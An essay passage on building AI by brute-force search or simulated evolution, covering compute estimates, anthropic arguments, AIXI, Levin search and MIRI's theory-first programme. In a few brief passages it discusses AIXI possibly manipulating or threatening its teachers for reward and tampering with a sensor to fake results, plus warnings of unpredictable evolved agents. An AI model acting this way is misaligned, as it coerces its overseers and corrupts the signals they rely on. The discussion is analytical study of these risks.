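Chalmers concluded that there will be AI before long, by which he meant within centuries, unless something such as a disaster or a decision not to build it prevents it. He defended the second premise on the grounds that evolution has no intelligence or foresight, so people, who have some of both, should be able to produce intelligence much faster.

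Chalmers listed several ways to resist the argument. Evolution might have had supernatural help, or needed a history too complicated to reproduce, or needed an enormous amount of luck. In response, he suggested adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, counting extraordinary luck as a miracle. The second premise then looks safer, but the first now includes the claim that evolution did not need extraordinary luck. This new version needs evidence beyond what supports the original first premise, which everyone who accepts evolution already accepts.

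Chalmers considered finding the right algorithms the main obstacle, and did not think faster hardware would be enough. He thought artificial evolution was one way to find those algorithms, along with machine learning and copying the brain.

Shulman and Bostrom noticed that people were using evolution to support two different conclusions. In what they called the argument from problem difficulty, people take our existence as a sign that building machine intelligence is not extremely hard, and trust engineers to find some way to do it. The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies on the brute-force proposal.

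The argument from problem difficulty doesn't require an estimate of computing power, but it needs a reason to think that what was feasible for evolution is feasible for engineers. In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman listed fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that people manage easily and evolution does not. He therefore treated evolution as an upper bound on difficulty. But bacteria have copied themselves from simple chemicals for billions of years, and in 2012 engineers could not build anything that did. Shulman and Bostrom warned that confidence in engineers has to come from outside the evolutionary argument, and that someone with enough of it would not need the argument.

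### Counting the neurons

For the argument from evolutionary algorithms, Shulman and Bostrom had to estimate how much natural selection a computer would repeat. They left out everything before nervous systems, since engineers with electricity don't have to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. They counted neurons rather than animals because evaluating a candidate by its behaviour requires running its brain, and the number of neurons determines how much computing that takes.

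Most animals with brains are insects. About $10^{19}$ insects are alive at any time, and a fruit fly has about $10^5$ neurons. If every insect had as many, the total would be $10^{24}$ neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals, which gave $10^{25}$. Humans before agriculture had fewer than $10^{18}$ neurons among them, which hardly affected the total.

Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. To simulate a billion years in one year, a computer would have to run $10^9$ times faster than life. The speed it needs is therefore

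$$10^{25} \text{ neurons} \times (\text{FLOPS per neuron}) \times 10^9.$$

Everything now depends on how detailed the simulated neurons are.

| Neuron model | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for the whole simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract models of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | $10^{34}$ to $10^{35}$ |
| Very simple neurons | $10^3$ | $10^{37}$ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | about $10^6$ | about $10^{40}$ |
| Neurons with many compartments | about $10^9$ to $10^{10}$ | about $10^{43}$ to $10^{44}$ |

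The paper's printed range is $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ FLOPS. The high end is right, but the low end is a thousand times smaller than the paper's inputs imply. It may come from an earlier version of the calculation. Shulman and Bostrom mention that most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons, and a calculation with a thousand neurons per insect, no other animals, and one FLOPS per neuron would give $10^{31}$. This is only a guess, but the sentence that contains the range gives the number of neurons as $10^{25}$.

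The correction strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that even another century of growth in computing power would not close the gap. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at $10^{16}$ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century at that rate would add 15 orders of magnitude, bringing the K computer's successors almost exactly to the printed low end of $10^{31}$. Reaching the corrected low end of $10^{34}$ would take about 120 years, and reaching the figure for the most detailed neurons would take almost 190.

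The count also leaves out the bodies that brains control and the world those bodies live in. Evolution already had a physical world, but a programmer has to compute one, and simulating it down to the particles would be infeasible. Robots in the real world would avoid that computation, but real time can't be sped up, and repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom thought that a simpler artificial world, designed to reward abstract reasoning, would probably work better than a copy of nature. They may be right, but Sims's creatures, which exploited errors in a much simpler world, suggest that designing one is not easy.

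### How much a better search could save

Repeating evolution exactly would be inefficient, because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often works against them. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from learning. Much of natural selection acts on other traits, as when immune systems and parasites evolve in response to each other. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck where an engineer would notice the problem and change the conditions.

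Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding this waste would save many orders of magnitude, but they could not say whether it would be 5, 10 or 25. Saving 5 would still leave at least $10^{29}$ FLOPS, while saving 25 would leave $10^9$ FLOPS with the most abstract neuron model, less than a home computer could do in 2012. They doubted that the savings would be large enough for the argument to succeed. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 evolution anchor uses a similar count as a high estimate.

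Two years later Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, was more willing to guess. Under the name paulfchristiano, he commented on a discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (KatjaGrace, 2014). He took the requirement to be between $10^{30}$ and $10^{40}$ FLOPS for a year. He guessed that success might be worth \$500 billion, which would pay for about $10^{20}$ FLOPS for a year, so the gap was between 10 and 20 orders of magnitude. He then listed three ways it might shrink:

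- **Gradients.** Christiano thought that using gradient descent instead of testing each variant separately could save up to 10 orders of magnitude.
- **Faster tests.** An hour in a carefully designed environment might reveal as much about a candidate as a natural lifetime, which would save about 5.
- **Better variation.** Even people with a weak understanding of evolution could choose better mutation rates and kinds of mutation, and use the scores of a candidate's ancestors. This might save a few more.

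If the three savings multiply, and the last is 3 orders of magnitude, together they reduce the computing needed by 18 orders of magnitude. That closes most of the gap, or all of it if the true requirement is near the low end. With the corrected range of $10^{34}$ to $10^{44}$, the gap is 14 to 24 orders of magnitude, and 18 is still enough for the lower part of that range. But the savings may overlap. For example, a method that uses gradients instead of random mutation gains little from better mutation rates.

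Christiano estimated a more than 1% chance that a clean theory of evolution would make the project feasible with 2014 computers. Such a theory would explain selection rather than minds, so the project could still proceed without a theory of intelligence. But it would no longer be brute force in any ordinary sense, because most of the reduction in computing would come from understanding the search.

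A commenter called leplen replied that the calculation left out the hard part, which was inventing a series of problems on which general intelligence does better than a collection of specialised tricks, and that nobody knew what had played this role for our ancestors. CAM-Brain's designers faced the same difficulty with their modules, and faster computers would not remove it.

The computing also uses energy. Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, accepted that artificial evolution sidesteps the problem of understanding intelligence, and asked what it would cost in electricity. If a population of $p$ candidates evolves for $g$ generations, and simulating and testing one candidate takes energy $e$, the total is

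$$E = g \times p \times e.$$

Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, estimated that a simulated robot with about as many neurons as a nematode worm uses 9 joules an hour, some 2,000 times as much as a living creature of that size. He scaled this up to a brain like ours and got about 0.1 exajoules per candidate (an exajoule is $10^{18}$ joules). He then multiplied by one million to account for generations, populations, competing species and failed runs, a factor he called very optimistic, and got 100,000 exajoules. Humanity used 539 exajoules in 2010, so at that rate the search would take all of humanity's energy for almost 200 years.

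This estimate depends heavily on how efficient the computers are. The K computer drew about 13 megawatts. At that efficiency, the hypothetical candidate described earlier, with simple neurons and a twenty-year upbringing, would need less than a thousandth of Winfield's 0.1 exajoules. A million of them would use about seven weeks of humanity's energy instead of 200 years. The factor of one million is even less certain, since Genesys tested 13 million candidates just to find one that could follow a trail.

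### Why our own existence is weak evidence

All these estimates assume that evolution on Earth was not extraordinarily lucky, as it would have been if only one planet in $10^{1000}$ succeeds.

We can't dismiss such luck just because it is improbable, since anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that happens on most planets or almost none. This bias is called an observation selection effect. Shulman's slides compare intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins have sonar, which suggests that it isn't extremely hard to evolve, because if it were, we would expect to find no animals with it. Our own intelligence isn't similar evidence, because we had to be intelligent to look for it.

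Baum's argument against blind search does not remove the difficulty. It counts only creatures on Earth, about $10^{35}$ according to a passage from Baum's book that Palermo (2020) quotes. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that Baum had not considered many planets. With $10^{40}$ trials on each of $10^{22}$ planets, blind search would still cover only strings of up to about 205 bits. But in an infinite universe with enough variation, even the most improbable accident happens somewhere, and the beings that result from it would wonder how it happened.

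Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Shulman and Bostrom illustrated the two main positions with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms and must judge how the coin landed.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who actually exist in some group, called the reference class. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and after tails only 1% are. Your room number is therefore 100 times as likely after heads as after tails, and the probability of heads is 100/101.

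Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, so you end up at even odds.

SSA and SIA give very different answers about evolution. If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, our existence is no evidence either way under SSA, because every one of them finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether that is common or rare. SIA multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily rather than with difficulty by about $10^{1000}$, because the easy hypothesis predicts that many times more beings like us. Even if other evidence made the hard hypothesis a trillion trillion times as likely, the easy one would still be favored by a factor of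 about $10^{976}$.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) does not favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, few observers would find that it had taken billions of years to evolve on their planet, or that no aliens had arrived first, yet we observe both. Under SIA, intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

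People who accept SIA can therefore accept the evolutionary argument with little further evidence, but this is also a reason to distrust SIA. Under the same reasoning, anyone who gives even the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. It seems unwise to base an engineering forecast on a principle that outweighs almost any observation. Under SSA, the evidence for the evolutionary argument has to come from biology.

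### What octopuses and the calendar can show

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved in our own line, not that it evolved in others, such as the octopus's. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since developed memory and tool use on separate branches. So, as Shulman and Bostrom argued, the steps from a worm's nervous system to a crow's or an elephant's were probably not extremely hard, and Moravec was right to give these animals so much weight.

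This evidence has several gaps. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and neurons may have been the lucky accident. Some hidden feature of that ancestor may also have made large brains possible later, just as eyes in very different animals depend on the same light-sensitive proteins. An octopus's intelligence may work in a way that could never be extended to human intelligence.

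The step from crow to human also happened only once. Mussini (2023) observes in *Children of time* that ours is the only species on Earth to have developed a technological civilisation, and people who estimate the number of civilisations elsewhere often treat human-like intelligence as a one-off. Shulman and Bostrom suggested that the first species to reach this level of intelligence may prevent others from following, by taking over the niche and driving its rivals extinct. In that case we would find ourselves alone even if the step was easy.

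The physicist Brandon Carter argued that the late appearance of intelligence on Earth suggests it is probably rare. Life on Earth has had about 4.4 billion years and has roughly 1.1 billion left before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. There is no reason for intelligence to typically take about as long to evolve as a planet stays habitable, so it probably takes either much less time or much more. If it took much less, we would expect to have appeared early. If it takes much more, most planets never produce observers, and the few that do must produce them before becoming uninhabitable, as ours did.

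The same timing limits how many lucky steps there could have been. Robin Hanson compared them to locks that a burglar has to pick one after another, by trial and error, within an hour. Among the burglars who succeed, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years both take about the same fraction of an hour, because anyone who spent longer failed. The time left at the end is also about as long as the time spent on each hard lock.

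In evolution, a hard step is one that would normally take longer than the whole habitable period of the planet. The chance of completing $n$ such steps by time $t$ is proportional to $t^n$. Among planets that succeed within 5.5 billion years, the share that finish in the first 4.4 billion is therefore

$$\left(\frac{4.4}{5.5}\right)^n = 0.8^n.$$

This probability is 21% for seven hard steps, the figure Shulman and Bostrom report from Hanson, about 1% for twenty, and about two in ten billion for a hundred. A long series of hard steps is therefore very unlikely, and Shulman estimates in his slides that the number is probably between zero and seven. But the calculation cannot distinguish a hard step from an almost impossible one, for the same reason that the burglars' times cannot. The timing is also consistent with a single step that had odds of one in $10^{1000}$.

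Where the hard steps fell in evolution matters more to someone who wants to build a mind. In this model they are spread fairly evenly over time. If there were seven, and the last came with humans, the chance that another occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is less than 1%. Hard steps such as the origin of life or of complex cells would make intelligence rare in the universe without making it harder to engineer, since a programmer starts with a working computer.

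Shulman and Bostrom considered it possible that the design of early neurons involved some hidden and extraordinary difficulty, and that existing models of neurons, although they predict a good deal, are wrong in some subtle but important way. If evolution overcame that difficulty by accident, a search that used accurate simulated neurons would benefit from the accident without having to repeat it. A search that used simpler neurons to save computing might leave out the feature that made large brains possible, and its designers would have no obvious way to tell.

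## 2000 to 2015: the case for a theory of intelligence first

Nobody has worked out what intelligence requires, so a search can leave out something essential without anyone noticing. In the 2000s several researchers argued that people should work out these requirements before building anything. Some tried to define intelligence mathematically, while others attacked the idea of building a mind without understanding it.

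In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Marcus Hutter, then at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, pointed out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, because a program could try every line of play. Driving a car or surviving in nature would still be hard, because nobody has stated exactly what those problems are. More computing power doesn't help a search if nobody can say what it should find, so Hutter set out to define the goal.

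### A score for any agent

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions of intelligence and extracted a common core, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned each part of that phrase into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. The agent's value in an environment $\mu$, written $V_\mu^\pi$ for an agent $\pi$, is the total reward it can expect there, which never exceeds 1. Its universal intelligence is a weighted sum over the set $E$ of all computable environments:

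$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, so these tests already reward the use of Occam's razor.

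Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it can earn some reward in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well a person would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and some learning algorithms might score higher.

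A brute-force search could in principle use this score as its test, in place of the experimenter's judgment that Turing relied on. Scoring a candidate requires no knowledge of how it works. No program can compute $K$, however, so a practical test has to estimate the score from a sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) made such an estimate in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* by running agents in randomly generated environments.

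The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also depend on the programming language, because the length of a program does. Changing the language changes every $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expected to be small for reasonable languages. But the weights are exponential, so a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that a badly chosen language can make the highest-scoring agent behave very foolishly, so a score means little unless the choice of language is justified.

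### AIXI

Hutter calls the agent with the highest possible score AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its rule for choosing an action in one line:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big) \sum_{q \in Q} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a_k$ and $r_k$ are the action and the reward in cycle $k$, $e_k$ is the observation and reward together, and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life. Each $q$ is a possible program for the world, written for a fixed universal computer, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. $Q$ is the set of programs that would output exactly the observations and rewards $e_1$ to $e_m$ when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$.

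The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of every program that would have produced everything AIXI has seen so far, followed by one particular future. The bracket contains the total reward in that future. The alternating sums and maxima work back from the end of AIXI's lifetime to the present, averaging over what the world might do and picking the best action at each step.

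Suppose that one cycle is left and only two programs fit the past. In the 10-bit program, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives none. In the 12-bit program, going right gives a reward of 3 and going left gives none. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 80%. The expected reward is then 0.8 for going left and 0.6 for going right, so AIXI goes left. If there were more cycles and going left gave no reward, AIXI would discard the shorter program and go right from then on.

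The formula has no separate part for logic, creativity or language. Hutter expected these abilities to appear wherever they help collect reward, but he had proved only some of this.

Even a perfect learner has limits. Hutter described two worlds in which the first action leads either to full reward forever or to none, and the right action in one is the wrong action in the other. No agent can do well in both, because it finds out which world it is in only after it has acted. A robot that started with no knowledge, as AIXI does, would have a similar problem. Hutter wrote that without a teacher, its battery would run out before it learned to recharge.

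### The search comes back

AIXI evaluates infinitely many programs, some of which never stop, so no computer can run it. Hutter therefore designed AIXI*tl*, a version limited to programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per decision. It first generates every string of a certain length and keeps those that prove that some program never overestimates its future reward. In each cycle it runs every program with such a proof and takes the action of the one that predicts the most reward.

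Each decision takes time of the order of

$$t \cdot 2^{l}.$$

If $l$ is 309 bits, there may be about $10^{93}$ programs to run, so Bremermann's planet-sized computer could need its whole history to make one decision. The search for proofs, which Hutter acknowledged was "blind exhaustive search", adds even more time than that because the proofs are longer than the programs.

A much older method works in a similar way. In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin, in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, considered problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. He stated that for each such problem there is an algorithm that is as fast as any other, apart from a constant factor and a comparatively small added term. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains how it works. The algorithm runs all programs at once, gives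 a program of length $\ell(p)$ a share $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of the computing time, and checks whatever each one produces. A simple variant gives the first program every second step, the next program every second step of those left over, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. If some program $p$ produces a solution, Levin's search finds one within

$$2^{\ell(p)} \times (\text{time to run } p \text{ and check its answer}).$$

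A 20-bit program that takes one second to run and check would turn up within 12 days. A 40-bit program could take 35,000 years.

Levin's guarantee holds because any cleverer method is itself a program that the search is already running. That includes simulated evolution, gradient descent and whatever a future theorist might invent. The "constant factor" is the slowdown from not knowing which program to pick. Someone who understands a problem well enough to write a 1,000-bit method for it can solve it up to $2^{1000}$ times faster than someone who has to wait for Levin's search to find that method.

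The search also needs a quick way to test each candidate for intelligence, and none exists. Raising and testing the hypothetical candidate described earlier takes about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The $6 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP that would find a one-in-a-million candidate is therefore enough to test about a million candidates, which would guarantee success only if a 20-bit program could generate a suitable brain.

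Hutter reduced Levin's constant factor to 5. His algorithm spends 10% of its time searching all possible proofs for programs that provably solve the problem, 10% working out how long those programs will take, and 80% running the one that looks fastest. For large enough problems, it comes within a factor of 5 of the fastest program whose correctness and speed can be proved. But the proof search adds a fixed delay that doubles with every bit of the proof's length. A proof of 100 bits, about 12 characters, would add more than $10^{32}$ steps. Hutter called such constants "tremendous", and noted that the method does not help with poorly specified problems.

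AIXI is a theory of what an ideally intelligent agent would do, but it leaves open how to build one that needs only a practical amount of computing. Hutter had deliberately separated how much experience an agent needs from how much computing it needs. For example, the program that recovers a message from a standard public-key cipher is short, so AIXI would need very little experience to learn it, but running it takes a great deal of computing because it has to find the prime factors of an enormous number.

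Theory led to some working programs. One approximation replaced the set of all programs with a small family of models that predict the next symbol from the last few, and sampled possible futures at random instead of considering every one. According to Hutter, the same program learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pacman without being given the rules. He wrote that it would be sensational if a single algorithm could learn the hundreds of other arcade games of the 1980s. By 2015 DeepMind, which Legg had co-founded, had a single algorithm that learned dozens of them, but it worked by training a neural network.

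Hutter also raised a possibility that would favour brute force. Evolution performed an enormous amount of computation and may have stored some of the results in our genes as knowledge that guides our reasoning. No short formula could recover that knowledge quickly. If efficient intelligence depends on it, researchers could not derive an efficient mind from a simple definition, however exact, and would have to copy the knowledge from humans or compute it again.

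### Yudkowsky's five proposals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also wanted a theory first, but did not expect it to be simple. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described intelligence as many specialised parts that depend on each other, and blamed AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain everything. He argued that knowing that neurons produce intelligence doesn't explain intelligence, just as knowing that a bicycle consists of atoms doesn't tell anyone how to arrange them.

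Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, listed five common proposals for building AI:

1. Estimate how many operations a brain performs per second, buy a supercomputer that fast, and run the best available neural network algorithms on it.
2. Wait for the Internet to become so large and complex that intelligence emerges from it.
3. Program a huge number of common-sense facts into a computer.
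4. Scan the brain in enough detail to duplicate its parts.
5. Use an enormous amount of computing power to evolve AI.

In his view, all five let people believe they could build AI without knowing exactly how intelligence works. He conceded that copying the brain and evolving AI would eventually work with enough resources, although evolution might require a computer the size of the Moon and a quintillion simulated planets.

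Physics seems to allow this. Even with Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed neurons, simulating a quintillion ($10^{18}$) planets would take about $10^{62}$ FLOPS, while Bremermann's limit for a computer with the mass of the Moon is about $10^{73}$ bits per second. But the concession also assumes that evolution on Earth wasn't too lucky. If only one planet in $10^{1000}$ produces intelligence, a quintillion planets are far too few.

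Yudkowsky did not make the same concession about running neural networks on a supercomputer, the proposal closest to how companies built the leading systems of 2026.

His main complaint was that people who don't know how intelligence works come to believe it is inherently chaotic and impenetrable, and so mistake their own ignorance for a fact about the subject. He compared them to alchemists, who memorised what acids do to various substances and complained about how hard it was to make the Philosopher's Stone. They did not realise that they lacked chemistry, which later made much of their work easy to understand.

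This is a fair criticism of anyone who argues that intelligence must be incomprehensible because nobody has understood it yet, but the brute-force proposal doesn't depend on that argument. Even if intelligence is understandable, a large search could reach it decades before theorists do.

### What the commenters replied

One commenter, apparently the economist Robin Hanson, answered that some systems are a mass of details, and that mastering them means mastering the details. He added that anyone who relies on future insights has to ask how often such insights occur and how many more are needed, and he did not find the record encouraging. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether people will find them in a reasonable time. He was right, but whether a theory of intelligence comes before brain simulation depends on the second question, which he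 did not answer there.

Their disagreement about intelligence was smaller than it looks, since Yudkowsky's 2002 account already included many interacting parts. He expected those parts to follow principles that someone could learn. Another commenter doubted this and expected a lot of parameter tuning that nobody could explain. He pointed out that there are only so many short programs and that intelligence need not be one of them.

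One commenter expected insight to come to a researcher who already had 10,000 failed AI programs on a hard drive, in which case experiments would produce the theory, as Moravec had expected. Another asked why the same argument would not forbid people to build AI before they understood consciousness. Yudkowsky needs some reason to think that understanding intelligence is necessary, and evolution's successes, which involved no understanding, show that it isn't always.

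Someone also objected that Yudkowsky had underestimated evolution, because sexual reproduction combines good genes from two parents and can speed up the search by roughly the square root of the genome's length. For a genome of $10^{10}$ bits, that is a factor of 100,000. Yudkowsky answered that his estimate came from how long evolution had taken on Earth. Animals have reproduced sexually for most of that time, so estimates based on that history already include most of the speedup.

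### Nobody could say what it would do

Yudkowsky warned that brute force could be dangerous even if it worked. Someone who built an AI without understanding it, he wrote, would have no grounds to predict a good outcome, and for all they knew it would "go out and slaughter orphans". The designers of a search know how the winning program behaved during the test, but may have no idea why it behaved that way or what it would do elsewhere.

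The objection applies less to copying a particular person than to evolving a mind that has no original. An accurate emulation should behave much as the person would, at least at first, so people who knew that person could make reasonable predictions about it.

AIXI shows how a theory can help designers anticipate problems. Because AIXI is completely defined, Hutter could ask how it would treat the people who reward it, years before anyone could build anything like it. He thought it might manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward. Designers who know this in advance can look for a different goal, whereas designers of an evolved agent might not discover the problem until they see the agent do it. But most of Hutter's questions about AIXI's behaviour remained open, so the exact formula did not make the agent easy to predict.

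People make most technology safe by testing weak versions first and making them more powerful only when they behave well. A common reply is that engineers can do the same with AI. This works if behaviour changes gradually as power increases and early mistakes are survivable, but Yudkowsky doubted that either condition would hold for AI.

### First solve it with unlimited computing power

MIRI turned the demand for understanding into a method for choosing research problems. *MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 essay by its director, Nate Soares, recommends asking what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, for example with lots of computing power and very simple goals. One of MIRI's examples was a machine that makes as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to write a program that would do this, even for an unlimited computer. AIXI would maximise a reward signal,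 which it could do by tampering with the sensor that reports diamonds.

The model for this approach was Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a touring chess automaton, had a person inside, but his reason, that no machine could play chess, was wrong. Shannon described a program that could play perfectly, given enough time. It follows every line of play to the end, then works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move. He estimated that there were about $10^{120}$ possible lines, so a machine that examined a trillion every second would need more than $10^{100}$ years.

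Deep Blue beat Kasparov 47 years later. *Mechanical Turk (example)*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped create, argues that someone who can't solve a problem with infinite computing power certainly can't solve it with a limited amount. On this view, Poe was confused about what kind of work chess requires, while Shannon lacked only a fast enough computer.

The argument is logically correct, since any program that runs on a real computer would also run on an unlimited one. But nobody has to write the unlimited version first, because a search may find a practical program whose principle nobody has stated. With unlimited computing power, trying every program until one passes would also solve any problem that has a solution and a reliable test. The argument is therefore stronger for the problems MIRI chose, such as giving a machine the right goal, where much of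 the difficulty is the lack of a reliable test.

Chess was also an unusually favourable example. Shannon had explained in his paper how to make the impossible search practical, by looking only a few moves ahead and scoring positions on features such as the number of pieces each side has left. Deep Blue still worked broadly this way. Nobody found an equally direct way to get from AIXI to a practical mind.

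### What became of the programme

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, lists several gaps in the theory of ideal agents. One is how an agent can model a world that contains the agent itself. AIXI's formula places it outside the world it predicts, so it can't properly represent the possibility of something smashing its computer. Another is logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that the agent hasn't had time to prove or refute.

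In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, had twelve anonymous reviewers assess three of MIRI's recent papers. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, valued the reviews as a record of how experts reacted. The funder gave MIRI \$500,000 that year despite strong reservations about the research, and \$3.75 million in 2017.

By then the institute had its best-known technical result, an algorithm for logical uncertainty that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in September 2016. The algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a market and sets them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This was real progress on a question that had lacked a good answer. But the algorithm gets its guarantee by working through a list of all such strategies, so it is far too slow for practical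 use, like Levin's search and AIXI*tl*.

MIRI announced at the end of 2020 that a newer line of research, begun in 2017 and mostly kept private, had largely failed. In 2024 it shifted its main effort to policy and public communication, and the group working on the foundations of agents left to continue independently. Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected such work to produce results in time. In September 2025 they published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. They still believed that people should understand such machines before building them, and hoped a halt would provide the time to do so.

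None of the leading AI systems of 2026 came out of this programme. That counts against it as a route to building AI, though building AI was never its main purpose. The programme also failed to produce a usable theory of safe goals within twenty years, which is better evidence that understanding intelligence can take longer than building it, as Hanson had suspected.

### Steam engines and aeroplanes

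Both sides have appealed to the history of engineering. Yudkowsky wrote that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know is that birds somehow fly, and that you need a concept of lift. Moravec had used flight to argue the opposite. Ben Goertzel, who supports theory-driven research, conceded in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) that nobody had a theory that could guide AI design as aerodynamics guides aircraft design. Which side the flight analogy supports depends on how much theory the early aircraft builders had.

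The steam engine is the better case for building first, because people built and sold engines for more than a century without a correct theory of heat. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first general analysis of heat engines in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850.

They did understand something about the parts. Newcomen's engine filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed cold water into it. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure drove the piston down. Experimenters in the 17th century had shown that the atmosphere exerts pressure and had measured it. In 1690 Denis Papin had moved a piston by condensing steam beneath it. Historians disagree about how much of this Newcomen, an ironmonger, knew.

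Later improvements came largely from measurement. Around 1770 John Smeaton built a test engine, changed one feature at a time and recorded how much work he got from each bushel of coal. He roughly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's design. His search was guided by a good measure of performance and required no theory of heat. James Watt went further by asking where the steam was going. He found the engine wasted most of it reheating the cylinder after each spray of cold water, and in 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel. Watt traced a weakness to its cause, which Turing had expected an experimenter to do better than evolution.

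The Wright brothers had more theory than Newcomen. Engineers already treated lift as a force that they could calculate:

$$L = k \, S \, V^2 \, C_L$$

$S$ is the area of the wing, $V$ is its speed through the air, $C_L$ is a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and $k$ is a constant for air pressure. This is the concept of lift that Yudkowsky asked for, and it predates the aeroplane. But the numbers were unreliable, and the Wrights' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. Part of the error came from $k$. Engineers used 0.005, which they attributed to the same John Smeaton, but the Wrights found that about 0.0033 was closer.

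They built a wind tunnel from a wooden box that autumn and tested up to 200 small wing shapes in it within a few months. At one full-sized glider a year, the same tests would have taken two centuries. The tunnel worked because an experimenter can measure a wing's lift without building the rest of the aircraft. Ashby thought this kind of separation made large searches possible. The brothers also designed their propellers by treating each blade as a rotating wing. They flew in December 1903. Wilhelm Kutta had published a calculation of the lift on a curved surface in 1902, but the Wrights did not use it, and Ludwig Prandtl's theory of finite wings came only during the First World War.

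In both cases the builders worked without a complete theory, but they knew which quantities mattered and could measure them easily. People who plan to evolve a mind have good models of neurons, which roughly correspond to Newcomen's knowledge of steam and air. But they have no counterpart to $C_L$ that they could measure on a small piece of brain to learn how much it would contribute to the intelligence of the whole.

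The analogies also don't rebut the warning about unpredictable behaviour. Otto Lilienthal, whose tables the Wrights had relied on, died in 1896 after his glider crashed, and other people learned from his work and carried on. Early engineers as a group could recover from many mistakes, but Yudkowsky rejected the assumption that this would be true for AI.

Many would-be aviators before the Wrights had tried to copy birds more directly, with flapping wings. Birds show that this is possible in principle, but no one kept such a machine in the air by muscle power alone until 2010. The successful aeroplane had wings curved like a bird's, but they didn't flap and had no feathers. Someone who copies a brain without knowing what produces its intelligence can't tell which features to leave out, and so has to reproduce as much of it as possible.

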